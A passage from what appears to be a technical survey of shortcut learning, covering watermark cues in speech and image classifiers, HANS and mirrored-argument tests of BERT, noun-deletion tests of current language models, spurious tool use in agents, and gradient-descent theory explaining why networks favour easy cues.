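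Pairs of pictures that differ only in the cue avoid most of these difficulties. Dermatologists often draw on the skin with violet ink next to a suspicious mole. Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial melanoma classifier on pictures of the same 130 lesions with and without such markings. The classifier recognised 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it, but the number of harmless moles it wrongly flagged rose from 17 to 58 out of 107 when ink was present.

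Differences between patients or hospitals can't explain the extra false alarms in these paired images. ImageNet-W, which adds Chinese lettering to photographs, has the same advantage. But the pairs don't show why a classifier reacts to the mark. It may have learned that ink goes with melanoma, because doctors mark the moles that worry them, or it may handle any unfamiliar mark badly. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a second classifier trained on data without that association.

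### Watermarked speech

One experiment makes this comparison with synthetic voices. Some companies that generate speech add an inaudible watermark so that others can check where a recording came from. Fake-speech detectors learn from real and synthetic clips. If only the synthetic clips have watermarks, a detector can learn to find the watermark instead of the signs of synthesis.

In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) trained two detectors on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and fake speech. Both had the same architecture and settings, but for one they added a watermark called PerTh to every fake training clip. They then tested both detectors on 71,237 other clips, varying which clips had the watermark.

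The researchers measured the equal error rate. A detector scores each clip on how fake it seems, and the researchers set the threshold so that the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real clips it flags. That share is the equal error rate, which is 50% for guessing.

| Watermark in the test | Trained without watermarks | Trained with watermarked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| On fake clips only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
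| On no clips | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| On all clips | 12.9% | 17.4% |
| On real clips only | 16.4% | 74.6% |

The results for the detector trained without watermarks change little from row to row, so the watermark itself has little effect on detectors. The other detector's errors must come from what it learned. When the cue is reversed, it does much worse than guessing because it tends to score real clips as more fake than fake ones. Two other architectures behaved similarly.

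As with the horse tag, the detector with the shortcut would look better in a same-source test, with an error rate of 0.7% against 10.7% for the other detector. On two outside collections of speech without watermarks, its error rate was about 9 percentage points higher than the other detector's.

The equal error rate can also hide the damage, because it lets the threshold change with each test, while a detector in use has a fixed one. With watermarks on all clips, 17.4% doesn't look much worse than 12.9%, but at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the detector with the shortcut flagged 58% of real watermarked clips as fake, and the other flagged 0.3%. It also missed 80% of the fakes without a watermark, compared with 37% for the other. Someone could therefore discredit a genuine recording by adding a watermark, or disguise a fake by removing one.

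Müller and Debus then tested a commercial detector on 100 real English clips. It flagged 4 of them as they were and 13 after the researchers added PerTh. The vendor confirmed that its training data contained a lot of speech with this watermark. (Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI, the company that makes PerTh.)

The results for other watermarks are less consistent. The detector flagged 10 clips with SilentCipher, 7 with AudioSeal and none with WavMark. It flagged 8 with all the watermarks added at once, fewer than with PerTh alone. The watermarks may interfere with one another, or 100 clips may be too few to show small differences.

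Removing the watermark from fakes had no effect on the commercial detector, which still caught nearly all of them. It seems to use the watermark as well as real signs of synthesis, much as the mixed rule for horses used both tag and shape. Using the watermark still leads it to flag some real speech.

### Sentences that defeat a rule

The hypothesis-only models of 2018 revealed cues in single words and sentence lengths. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models also use rough rules for comparing the two sentences. They wrote a test set called HANS to check three such rules, each of which treats a particular kind of hypothesis as following from the premise:

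| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: all the words of the hypothesis are in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor." | "The doctor paid the actor." |
| Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." | "The actor danced." |
| Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." | "The artist slept." |

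All three rules work well on ordinary data. In the MNLI training set, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap rule and 261 contradict it. Even the contradicting pairs may not prevent a model from learning the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model can handle these with a separate rule about negation.

HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of them. BERT, trained on MNLI, labelled 84% of the MNLI test set correctly. On the HANS pairs where the rules give the right answer, it was right 95% to 99% of the time. On the pairs where they give the wrong answer, it was right 16% of the time for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequence and 16% for constituent.

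Guessing would score 50%. A score far below that is more informative than an ordinary drop because it means the model makes the particular mistake the researchers predicted. Unfamiliar sentences might lower its score, but they would not obviously push nearly all its errors in the same direction.

But BERT didn't always follow the rules. It accepted every hypothesis that swapped the premise's subject and object, such as "The artist mentioned the senators" for the premise "The senators mentioned the artist". But it rejected about half of the hypotheses taken from a clause after "if" or "unless", even though the constituent rule implies accepting them.

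People found HANS difficult too. Online workers got 76% right, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, and three linguists got 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed (75% and 77%), so their mistakes don't seem to come from these rules. BERT scored nearly 100% after training on MNLI plus 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS. It was therefore able to learn when the hypothesis follows, but MNLI alone had apparently given it too little evidence to do so.

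### Arguments in a mirror

HANS consists of new sentences, so it differs from MNLI in style as well as in the cue. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) stayed closer to their original dataset by negating the claims in existing examples and flipping the labels.

In one collection of arguments, each example gives a claim, a reason and two candidate assumptions, called warrants. The model has to choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, only about three points below the average for untrained people.

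This was suspiciously good for a task that requires so much knowledge of the world, so Niven and Kao looked for words that give the answer away. They considered the examples in which a word appears in just one of the two warrants. The word's coverage is the share of all examples where this happens, and its productivity is the share of these in which the warrant with the word is the right one:

coverage = (examples with the word in one warrant only) / (all examples)

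productivity = (examples with the word in the right warrant only) / (examples with the word in one warrant only)

The strongest cue was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. In the test set its productivity was only 52%, barely above chance, so BERT can't have reached 77% by looking for "not" alone. But there were other cues, and a BERT model given only the warrants, without the claim or the reason, still reached 71% in its best run.

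Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% and conclude that cues explain all of BERT's performance. The sum is not convincing, because it combines the best of many runs from three different experiments, and because a model that uses the reason together with the warrant could be doing some of the reasoning the task was meant to test.

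The mirrored test is much better evidence. It pairs every example with a copy in which the claim is negated, which makes the other warrant the right one. For example, when the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it, the right warrant is that other search engines redirect to Google. Both versions have the same reason and the same two warrants, so a model that ignores the claim gives the same answer to both. It gets exactly one of each pair right, for an accuracy of 50%.

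BERT's best score fell from 77% to 53%, and its median score from 71% to about 50%. Evidently, it almost never used the claim successfully. Niven and Kao go further and write that BERT learned "nothing about argument comprehension". However, BERT had only 1,210 training examples, and it could answer most of them without using the claim. A BERT model trained on negated examples did beat chance, though Niven and Kao attribute this to new cues in the way claims and warrants match.

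### Current models

BERT is eight years old, and current language models usually answer such questions without special training on the collection. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested whether eight of these models still respond to the old cues. They deleted all the nouns from the sentence pairs and measured how well the models still performed. People find many of the resulting pairs difficult or impossible to label.

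They compared MNLI with ANLI, a collection whose writers had to invent hypotheses that fooled strong models, which leaves less room for simple cues. To compare models with different starting scores, they calculated the share of performance above chance that each model kept:

R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (score with nouns − chance)

With three labels, chance is 33.3%. A model that falls from 90% to 60% has an R of about 47. The table gives the results for some of the models and for RoBERTa, the 2019 model, which had special training:

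| Model | MNLI, intact | MNLI, kept without nouns | ANLI, intact | ANLI, kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

Every model except Grok 4.7 kept a much larger share on MNLI than on ANLI. The researchers found little sign that this was because the models remembered MNLI's answers from their training data, which they might have done because MNLI is old and widely copied. For the four models with public weights, the researchers compared pairs whose premise appears in a large public training corpus with pairs whose premise doesn't. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a clear difference, in both directions, and chance alone would produce about four.

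The researchers also built 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. When the researchers deleted the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. This advantage reversed when they deleted function words such as "not" instead. None of the models could have seen these pairs, so memorization can't explain the difference. However, two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses and may have exaggerated the habits they were asked to imitate.

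So current models still respond to the word cues that researchers found in 2018, but it is less clear how much they rely on them when the sentences are intact. With the nouns gone, a model has little other information, and guessing from "not" may be the best it can do. The scores on intact ANLI pairs suggest that at least some newer models depend less on cues than RoBERTa did, though RoBERTa may have scored low partly because ANLI's writers set out to fool models of its generation.

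Grok 4.7 is the only model in the study that reasons before it answers, and it did better on ANLI than on MNLI. Reasoning may reduce reliance on shortcuts, but one model tested on 400 pairs per task is too little evidence to tell whether reasoning made the difference.

For images, the evidence on newer models is more scattered. Zaigrajew and colleagues used matched pictures to show that CLIP and SigLIP still react to added watermarks. Chatbots can also answer many questions about pictures they haven't received. *Mask of Truth* covered parts of medical images and found that networks can rely on irrelevant parts of chest X-rays. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that shortcuts in large pretrained medical models can spread to later tasks.

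Shortcuts have also appeared in a newer kind of system, language-model agents that can call tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. These agents learn when to call a tool through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers trained an agent on factual questions, where searching helps, and mathematics problems, where it doesn't. They added a meaningless identifier resembling the name of a web index to some of the factual questions.

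Adding the same code to mathematics problems later made the agent search much more often. The measure of unnecessary searches rose by 19.9 on one collection of problems and by 39.2 on an easier one. A cue planted in the mathematics training problems didn't make the agent run much more code on factual questions, even though the imbalance in the training data was the same.

A likely reason is that the agent improved steadily on the factual questions during training but hardly at all on the mathematics, so it had little chance to associate the mathematics cue with success. An unnecessary search doesn't make an answer wrong, so a test that counts only right answers could miss this shortcut.

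## Theory and controlled training: why networks take the easy cue

Tests at new hospitals and on rewritten sentences show that networks rely on cues, but not why training gives a cue so much influence when a better feature is available. Logistic regression, a classifier simple enough to work through by hand, shows much of the same pattern.

### A classifier with two weights

Suppose we want to tell cows (y = +1) from camels (y = −1), and we describe each picture with two numbers. The first represents the animal's shape and always equals y. The second represents the background, grass or sand. It equals 3y in 90% of the pictures and −3y in the other 10%, which show cows on sand and camels on grass. The factor of 3 makes the background the stronger signal, much as the background often fills more of a photograph than the animal. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*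 (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyses this setup for a background signal of any strength.

Logistic regression computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "cow" if the score is positive. The product m = y·s is called the margin, and it is positive when the answer is right. Training starts with both weights at zero and lowers the average of ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) in small steps. In each step, every example changes weight i by an amount proportional to

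y·xᵢ / (1 + eᵐ)

At the start all margins are zero, so the denominator is 2 for every example. The first step is therefore proportional to

w₁: ½ (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.5

w₂: ½ (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3) = 1.2

The background gets more than twice the weight of the shape. A cow on sand has a margin of 0.5 − 3 × 1.2 = −3.1, so the classifier labels it a camel, although the shape alone would give the right answer.

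*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition for very wide neural networks. Early in training, such a network learns the cue faster than the intended feature if

(strength of cue) × (2α − 1) > (strength of intended feature)

where α is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. In the cow example the left side is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and the right side is 1.

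Later steps correct the mistake. The factor 1/(1 + eᵐ) is close to zero for pictures with a large positive margin, so the typical pictures soon have little effect on the weights and the exceptions take over. With a step size of 1, the classifier gets all the pictures right after ten steps:

| Steps | Weight of shape | Weight of background | Background relative to shape | Margin of a cow on sand |
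|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 2.40 | −3.1 |
| 10 | 1.53 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.3 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 12.2 |

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent on this loss approaches the direction with the largest margin in the long run. We find that direction by taking the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Here the constraints are w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1. Adding them gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is (1, 0), which ignores the background.

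However, the approach is very slow. The background's weight stops changing when the two groups of pictures pull on it equally, which for large margins happens when

0.9 e^(−3w₂) = 0.1 e^(3w₂), so w₂ = (ln 9)/6 ≈ 0.37

The classifier's weight on the background never goes away. It matters less over time only because the weight on the shape keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the number of training steps. Training for a million steps instead of 1,000 only halves the background's relative weight. A classifier stopped after 1,000 steps would still mislabel a cow if the sand signal were about six times as strong as in training.

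Nagarajan and colleagues found a similar effect in neural networks. They made two copies of each picture in a set, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. Then they repeated the agreeing copies until there were ten for each disagreeing one. The repeats add no new information and do not change the largest-margin solution, but networks trained on the larger set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue at test time.

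### A cue without exceptions, and a cue that is missing

If all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand, every training example pulls the weights in the direction (1, 3), so training can't separate the two features. The smallest weights that give a margin of 1 are (0.1, 0.3). With these weights, a cow on sand has a margin of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and is misclassified. More training won't correct this, because the classifier already gets every training picture right.

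Every picture in the example has either grass or sand, so a misleading background pushes the classifier toward the wrong answer. A watermark is often just absent, which we can represent by setting the background signal to 0 in the last example. The margin is then 0.1, which is still positive, so the classifier is right. But an animal's shape in real pictures is less reliable than x₁, and with such a small margin, a slightly unusual animal could be enough to cause a mistake.

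The horse tag is a milder case still, since it appeared on only about a fifth of the horse pictures. Suppose half of a collection shows horses, and the second number is 3 for a picture with a tag and 0 for any other. The first step is then proportional to 0.5 for shape and ½ × 0.1 × 3 = 0.15 for the tag. The classifier gets untagged horses right from the start. A car with a tag pasted on it scores −0.5 + 0.45 = −0.05, so the classifier only just rejects it, and would accept a tagged car that looked a little like a horse. Only horses have tags in the training pictures, so training never lowers the tag's weight.

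### When the largest margin uses the cue

In the cow example, enough training almost removes the influence of the cue. With more realistic data it may not.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain the reliance on easy cues by the number of training examples. When they fitted linear classifiers to handwritten digits, the weights needed for a margin of 1 grew with the size of the training set, perhaps because a larger set contains more unusual digits. A classifier that uses only the digit's shape needs weights large enough for the whole set. If a cue handles the many typical examples, the shape weights only have to handle the few exceptions and can be much smaller. The largest-margin classifier is the one that reaches that margin with the smallest weights overall, so it uses the cue.

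Random noise can have a similar effect. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used almost the same data as the cow example, but with a cue of strength 10 and 298 extra features of pure noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples where the cue agreed with the label 90% of the time, then tested it on data where the cue agreed 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the classifier got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples.

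The classifier used the cue for the typical examples and memorised the hundred or so exceptions by their noise. Noise doesn't repeat, so memorising it didn't help with new exceptions, and the classifier got only about 30% of them right. The classifier had 300 weights for 1,000 examples, so having more weights than data can't explain the result. Puli and colleagues proved that the largest-margin solution depends more on the cue than on the perfect feature if the cue is strong enough, exceptions are few enough and there are enough noise features.

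Long training is therefore a poor safeguard against shortcuts. It helps less when the model can use irrelevant detail to memorise the exceptions, and photographs contain a lot of such detail.

### Simplicity bias

Unlike logistic regression, where each feature has a fixed strength, a neural network computes its own features, and some are harder to compute than others. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary between two classes. One cut is enough if all the positive examples lie to the right of zero and all the negative ones to the left, but classes that alternate in five bands along a line need four.

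One experiment trained networks on data with 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. A single threshold separated the classes on one feature, while the classes fell into five bands on each of the other 49. To find out which features the networks used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link with the label. When they shuffled the simple feature, the networks did no better than guessing. When they shuffled all 49 others at once, the networks' accuracy and confidence stayed the same. The networks could learn the banded features, since they reached 100% accuracy on them when the simple feature was missing.

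An experiment with images had the same result. Each picture had a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other, and zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle half alone.

Ignoring the vehicles didn't lower these networks' accuracy on a same-source test. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues limited the simple feature to predicting at most 95% of the labels and gave the networks several seven-band features that predicted all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature and got about 95% of the test examples right, although the same kinds of network got 100% without it. The shortcut therefore lowered accuracy even on data from the same source, and a search over training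 settings didn't prevent this.

The paper calls this simplicity bias "extreme", which is accurate for its datasets, because the researchers built them with a large gap in simplicity between features that don't otherwise interact. Real cues and real objects are less cleanly separated. The Fisher vector classifier, for instance, used the horse tag and still recognised many untagged horses. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work relied on partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

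### Predictivity and availability

The number of cuts in a boundary can't explain why a network would use a large object in preference to a small one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* covers both cases by separating two properties of a feature. Its predictivity ρ is the chance that the feature, taken alone, indicates the right label:

ρ = P(y = sign(z))

Here z is the feature's value. The feature's availability is whatever makes a model use it more than its predictivity justifies. The researchers varied availability by multiplying a feature by a constant, like the 3 in the cow example, or by passing it through several layers of a random network, which makes it harder to recover.

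Some use of a less predictive feature may be sensible, since two imperfect clues can be better than one. The researchers therefore compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. They defined

shortcut bias = (network's reliance on the shortcut) − (best classifier's reliance on the shortcut)

Reliance runs from −1, for a model that uses only the intended feature, to +1, for one that uses only the shortcut.

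The intended feature had a predictivity of 0.9. When the shortcut was equally predictive but had a larger scale, networks preferred it. With a large enough scale, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and in one example the bias toward it was 0.53. This bias was larger in deeper networks and small in networks without nonlinear units.

In a version with pictures, the colours of a circle and a square each helped predict the label. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was four times as large as the square, even if that colour was the less predictive of the two. This could help explain why networks so often use backgrounds. It doesn't explain why they use the horse tag, which is small, though the tag has the advantage of always looking the same.

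The paper also has a theory of the effect, based on the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a very wide network as a linear model with a fixed set of features. If feature i has scale aᵢ, and μᵢ is the distance of each class's average from zero (which grows with predictivity), the difference in sensitivity between the two features has the same sign as

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

So the feature with the larger product of scale and μ has the advantage. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 0.85 to μ = 1.04, so the less predictive feature has the advantage if its scale is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The formula gives only the direction of the bias. The difference first appears in a ninth derivative, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a trained network.

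The same theory finds no such bias in linear networks. This seems to conflict with the cow example, where the classifier is linear and the scale of 3 matters a great deal. The difference is probably due to the loss function. The paper's experiments used squared error, and a linear model that minimises squared error makes the same predictions however we scale its features, provided it trains for long enough. In logistic regression, scale matters early in training, and it matters permanently if the cue has no exceptions. I would not conclude from this paper that linear models are safe. I would also not conclude, as the paper does, that shortcut bias is inevitable in nonlinear models, because the proof covers two-layer networks and uses several approximations.

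In a more natural test, the researchers trained ResNet-18 on photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The bird had a predictivity of 0.99. As they made the background more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds in the wrong setting fell much faster than that of the best statistical classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey all raised accuracy on these pictures. Networks pretrained on ImageNet responded to the same changes, but the pretraining seemed to help.

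Availability is harder to measure in data that nobody designed. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of availability rose when the cue agreed with the label more often, so the measure mixes availability with predictiveness, which the definition keeps separate. The measure can also miss a cue if the network learns another cue sooner.

### Gradient starvation

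The factor 1/(1 + eᵐ) in the cow example also explains how a strong cue can prevent a network from learning anything else. When the cue alone gives an example a large margin, that example nearly stops changing the weights, including those of features the network has barely begun to learn. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this. (The gradient is the list of changes that a training step makes to the weights.)

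Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned it into a definition. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger lowers the trained network's response to j. The cow example without exceptions meets this definition. For a background of strength c, the final weights are

w₁ = 1/(1 + c²), w₂ = c/(1 + c²)

The shape gets a weight of 1 without a background signal, 0.5 with a background signal of strength 1, and 0.1 with one of strength 3, even though it is equally informative in all three cases.

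Pezeshki and colleagues compare shortcut learning to studying a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can reproduce every move in the book by following the arrows, and once it does, nothing in training pushes it to learn chess. They object only that the network stops there, even though the book contains everything it would need to learn the game.

To test the idea, they changed the loss to penalise large outputs instead of large weights, a method they call spectral decoupling. This stops examples from reaching very large margins, so they continue to affect the weights. They tried the method on a task of telling blond from dark hair in pictures of celebrities, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data. A standard ResNet-50 was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% in its worst group. With the new penalty, overall accuracy fell to 91.6%, while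 accuracy in the worst group rose to 83.2%. This suggests that the data already contained the information needed for the rare group, though the method had four settings to tune for this task.

Their experiment with coloured digits is less convincing as evidence of starvation. The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and colour matched the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 80% in the other. Because the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits, shape could predict at most 75% of the labels. Colour was the better guide in training, so any method that fits the training data would use it. On test data that reversed the link between colour and label, a standard network got 23.7% right, and spectral decoupling raised this to 68.4%. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the method's settings with access to the test data.

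However, one result supports their account. On blank pictures with only the misleading colour, the standard network and the new one both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour. When the digit was also visible, the new network mostly followed its shape. It had learned the shape without losing the colour, just as the cow classifier keeps a background weight of 0.37.

### A signal that needs two inputs

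Most of this theory treats the network as nearly linear, but LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer network that learns its own features by ordinary training. The inputs are long lists of +1s and −1s. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label. The third number is a cue that usually equals the label, and the rest are noise.

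They proved that the network learns the cue first, and that the cue's weight grows exponentially. Growth then slows because the typical examples have large margins, which also suppress learning of the XOR rule. If exceptions are rare enough, the network classifies almost all the typical examples correctly and almost all the exceptions incorrectly, even with about as much data as it would need to learn the XOR rule if there were no cue.

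The theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. For a constant share, the researchers have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the XOR rule and keeps the cue in a separate group of units. If that holds up, it would be the nonlinear version of the cow example, in which the network eventually learns the right rule from the exceptions but keeps the cue.

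None of these experiments used a current large model. Such models usually learn from far more varied data before being adapted to a task, so they may already have the intended feature in a readily available form. The mechanism could still operate when someone fine-tunes them on a small dataset with a strong cue, but we can't tell from the theory how often that happens.

### Watermarks and negations

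The training procedure doesn't depend on whether the numbers come from a photograph or a sentence, so a model can learn "not" as a sign of contradiction just as it learns a tag as a sign of a horse. But a tag has nothing to do with horses, while "not" is part of what a sentence means. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* makes this distinction precise using two concepts from causal analysis. A feature is necessary if the label would change without it, and sufficient if adding it would produce the label. Punctuation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a film review to be positive. A negation can be necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because its effect depends on the other words.

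Consider 100 one-phrase reviews:

| Review | Label | Number |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | Positive | 40 |
| "not bad" | Positive | 10 |
| "bad" | Negative | 10 |
| "not good" | Negative | 40 |

Suppose that out of 100 reviews, 40 read "good", 40 "not good", 10 "bad" and 10 "not bad". A model that answers "negative" whenever it finds "not", and "positive" otherwise, gets 80 of them right. This is a shortcut, and it fails on "bad" and "not bad". If we delete "not" from every review, half of the 80 that now read "good" are positive and half are negative, and the 20 that read "bad" are also evenly split, so no model can do better than guessing. With 25 reviews of each kind instead, "not" alone would predict nothing, but a model that combined it with the adjective could still get every review right.

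The correct rule for the reviews is an XOR rule, like LaBonte and Muthukumar's. In their data the cue is a separate third number, so the rule would still work without it, but in the reviews the cue is one of the two inputs the rule needs.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, go further and argue that in complex language tasks, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. In an ideal collection by this standard, no word would predict the label on its own. People who write examples always have some habits, and the larger the collection, the easier these are to detect. Suppose a word appears in n hypotheses, of which 40% are contradictions when we would expect a third. A common test divides the difference by its standard error:

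z = (0.40 − 0.33) / √(0.33 × 0.67 / n)

For n = 90 this is about 1.3, which could easily be chance, but for n = 9,000 it is about 13. Gardner and colleagues used their own test to find subtler biases than earlier work had found, and they report that these biases inappropriately affected models.

This standard is useful for designing a test because it makes single-word rules worthless, but I find it less plausible as a description of what is wrong with a model. "Excellent" appears mostly in positive reviews, and a reader who sees it and expects a positive review isn't making a mistake unless the rest of the sentence contradicts that expectation. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) observes that on Gardner and colleagues' view, all correlations between words and labels have the same status. It contrasts this with a causal view, in which a correlation is spurious if it has no direct causal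 explanation. The causal view distinguishes a reviewer's punctuation habits from the word "excellent".

The division between irrelevant and informative cues doesn't match neatly with the one between images and text. Sentence length is usually irrelevant in text. The water around a boat and the cuts in a jigsaw puzzle carry some real information about what an image shows. So before changing a dataset or a model, we have to decide what role the cue should have, and we can't determine that from a heatmap or a drop in accuracy.

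For an irrelevant cue, the goal is simple to state. The model should give the same answer with and without it:

f(picture with tag) = f(picture without tag)

Deleting the cue from the training data is a reasonable way to make a network rely more on the intended feature, but the timing matters. In the cow example without exceptions, blanking out the background only at test time leaves the shape with a weight of 0.1, while retraining without the background raises that weight to 1.

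That requirement would be wrong for a partly relevant cue such as "not", because the model has to keep the cue and learn how it combines with the rest of the input. To learn this, it needs examples in which the cue appears with different labels, such as more reviews that say "not bad", or pairs of sentences that differ in a few words and have opposite labels. The cue's relevance also affects how we should judge a repair. Researchers have been surprised to find that a model's internal features still contain information about a cue after training meant to remove the shortcut. That may be a warning sign if the cue is a watermark, but a model needs information about "not" to understand sentences that contain it.

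## Trials of explanation methods on planted cues

Engineers who audit a finished model usually don't know which cues it relies on, and many use heatmaps and other explanations to look for them. Researchers can test whether this works by planting a cue and confirming that the model uses it. A useful explanation should mark the cue when the model relies on it and not when the model ignores it. It should also help people notice the cue when they don't already suspect it. Most favourable trials test only whether explanations mark a cue that the model uses.

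### Wolves, huskies and watermarked horses

In 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin ran the best-known study favourable to explanation methods. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then explained its answers with their own method, LIME. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* cites the study as one of the demonstrations that made explanations seem effective for finding shortcuts.

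LIME hides random parts of an input many times, records the model's score each time, and fits a simple formula to the results:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

Here zᵢ is 1 when part i is visible and 0 when it isn't, and the weight wᵢ is the importance of that part. Suppose a picture has two parts, snow and an animal, and the "wolf" score is 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only the snow, 0.3 with only the animal and 0.2 with neither. The formula fits these scores exactly if the snow has a weight of 0.6 and the animal has a weight of 0.1.

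Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to judge the classifier before and after they saw such explanations. Afterwards, fewer trusted it and more named snow as a likely cue. The explanations probably helped, but the same people judged the classifier twice, so part of the change may come from the second look. Snow is also easy to recognise and name.

Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, planted a less conspicuous cue by adding watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures in a set of ImageNet horses and zebras. They then trained a classifier that got about 95% of the pictures right. One program divided each picture into named parts, such as "grass" or "watermark", and another edited one part at a time. A counterfactual frequency table lists how often editing each kind of part changes the classifier's answer.

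When the program found a watermark and filled in the area behind it, the answer changed 24.5% of the time. This was the highest rate for any part that appeared in at least 20 pictures. These changes affected only 1.2% of all pictures, compared with 5.3% for trees, so someone reading individual explanations could easily have missed them.

These tables record how edits to a picture change the classifier's answer, so they are better evidence than a heatmap that the classifier uses a cue. But blurring a banner changed the answer 23.8% of the time and blurring rocks 21.7%, close to the 24.5% for the watermark. Without the same rates for a classifier trained on unmarked pictures, it is hard to tell how much of the 24.5% comes from the planted link. The researchers also told the program to look for watermarks, because its standard list of parts doesn't include them.

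### How much of the explanation lands on the cue

A model trained on pictures with a planted cue may still rely on the animal. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoided this problem by taking pairs of easily confused bird species and reassigning the labels at random, so that neither the species nor anything else in the original picture predicted the label. Then they altered part of every picture that had one of the two labels, for example with a watermark, a blur or a shift in colour.

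If each label keeps its original value with probability r, a model that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5 this is 50%, so a model that does much better must use the alteration. Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 got more than 95% of the test pictures right. For these, the researchers calculated the share of the heatmap that fell inside the area F that the alteration could affect:

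share(F) = (sum of |sᵢ| over the pixels in F) / (sum of |sᵢ| over all pixels)

Here sᵢ is the score of pixel i. The share should be close to 1, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, which treats the parts of an input as players in a game and divides the model's output among them. On average, it put 69% of the importance on an area that covered 40% of the picture. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would put 40% there, so SHAP got about halfway from an uninformative heatmap to a correct one. Someone looking at its heatmaps might well notice a watermark, but almost a third of the importance lay on pixels unrelated to the label.

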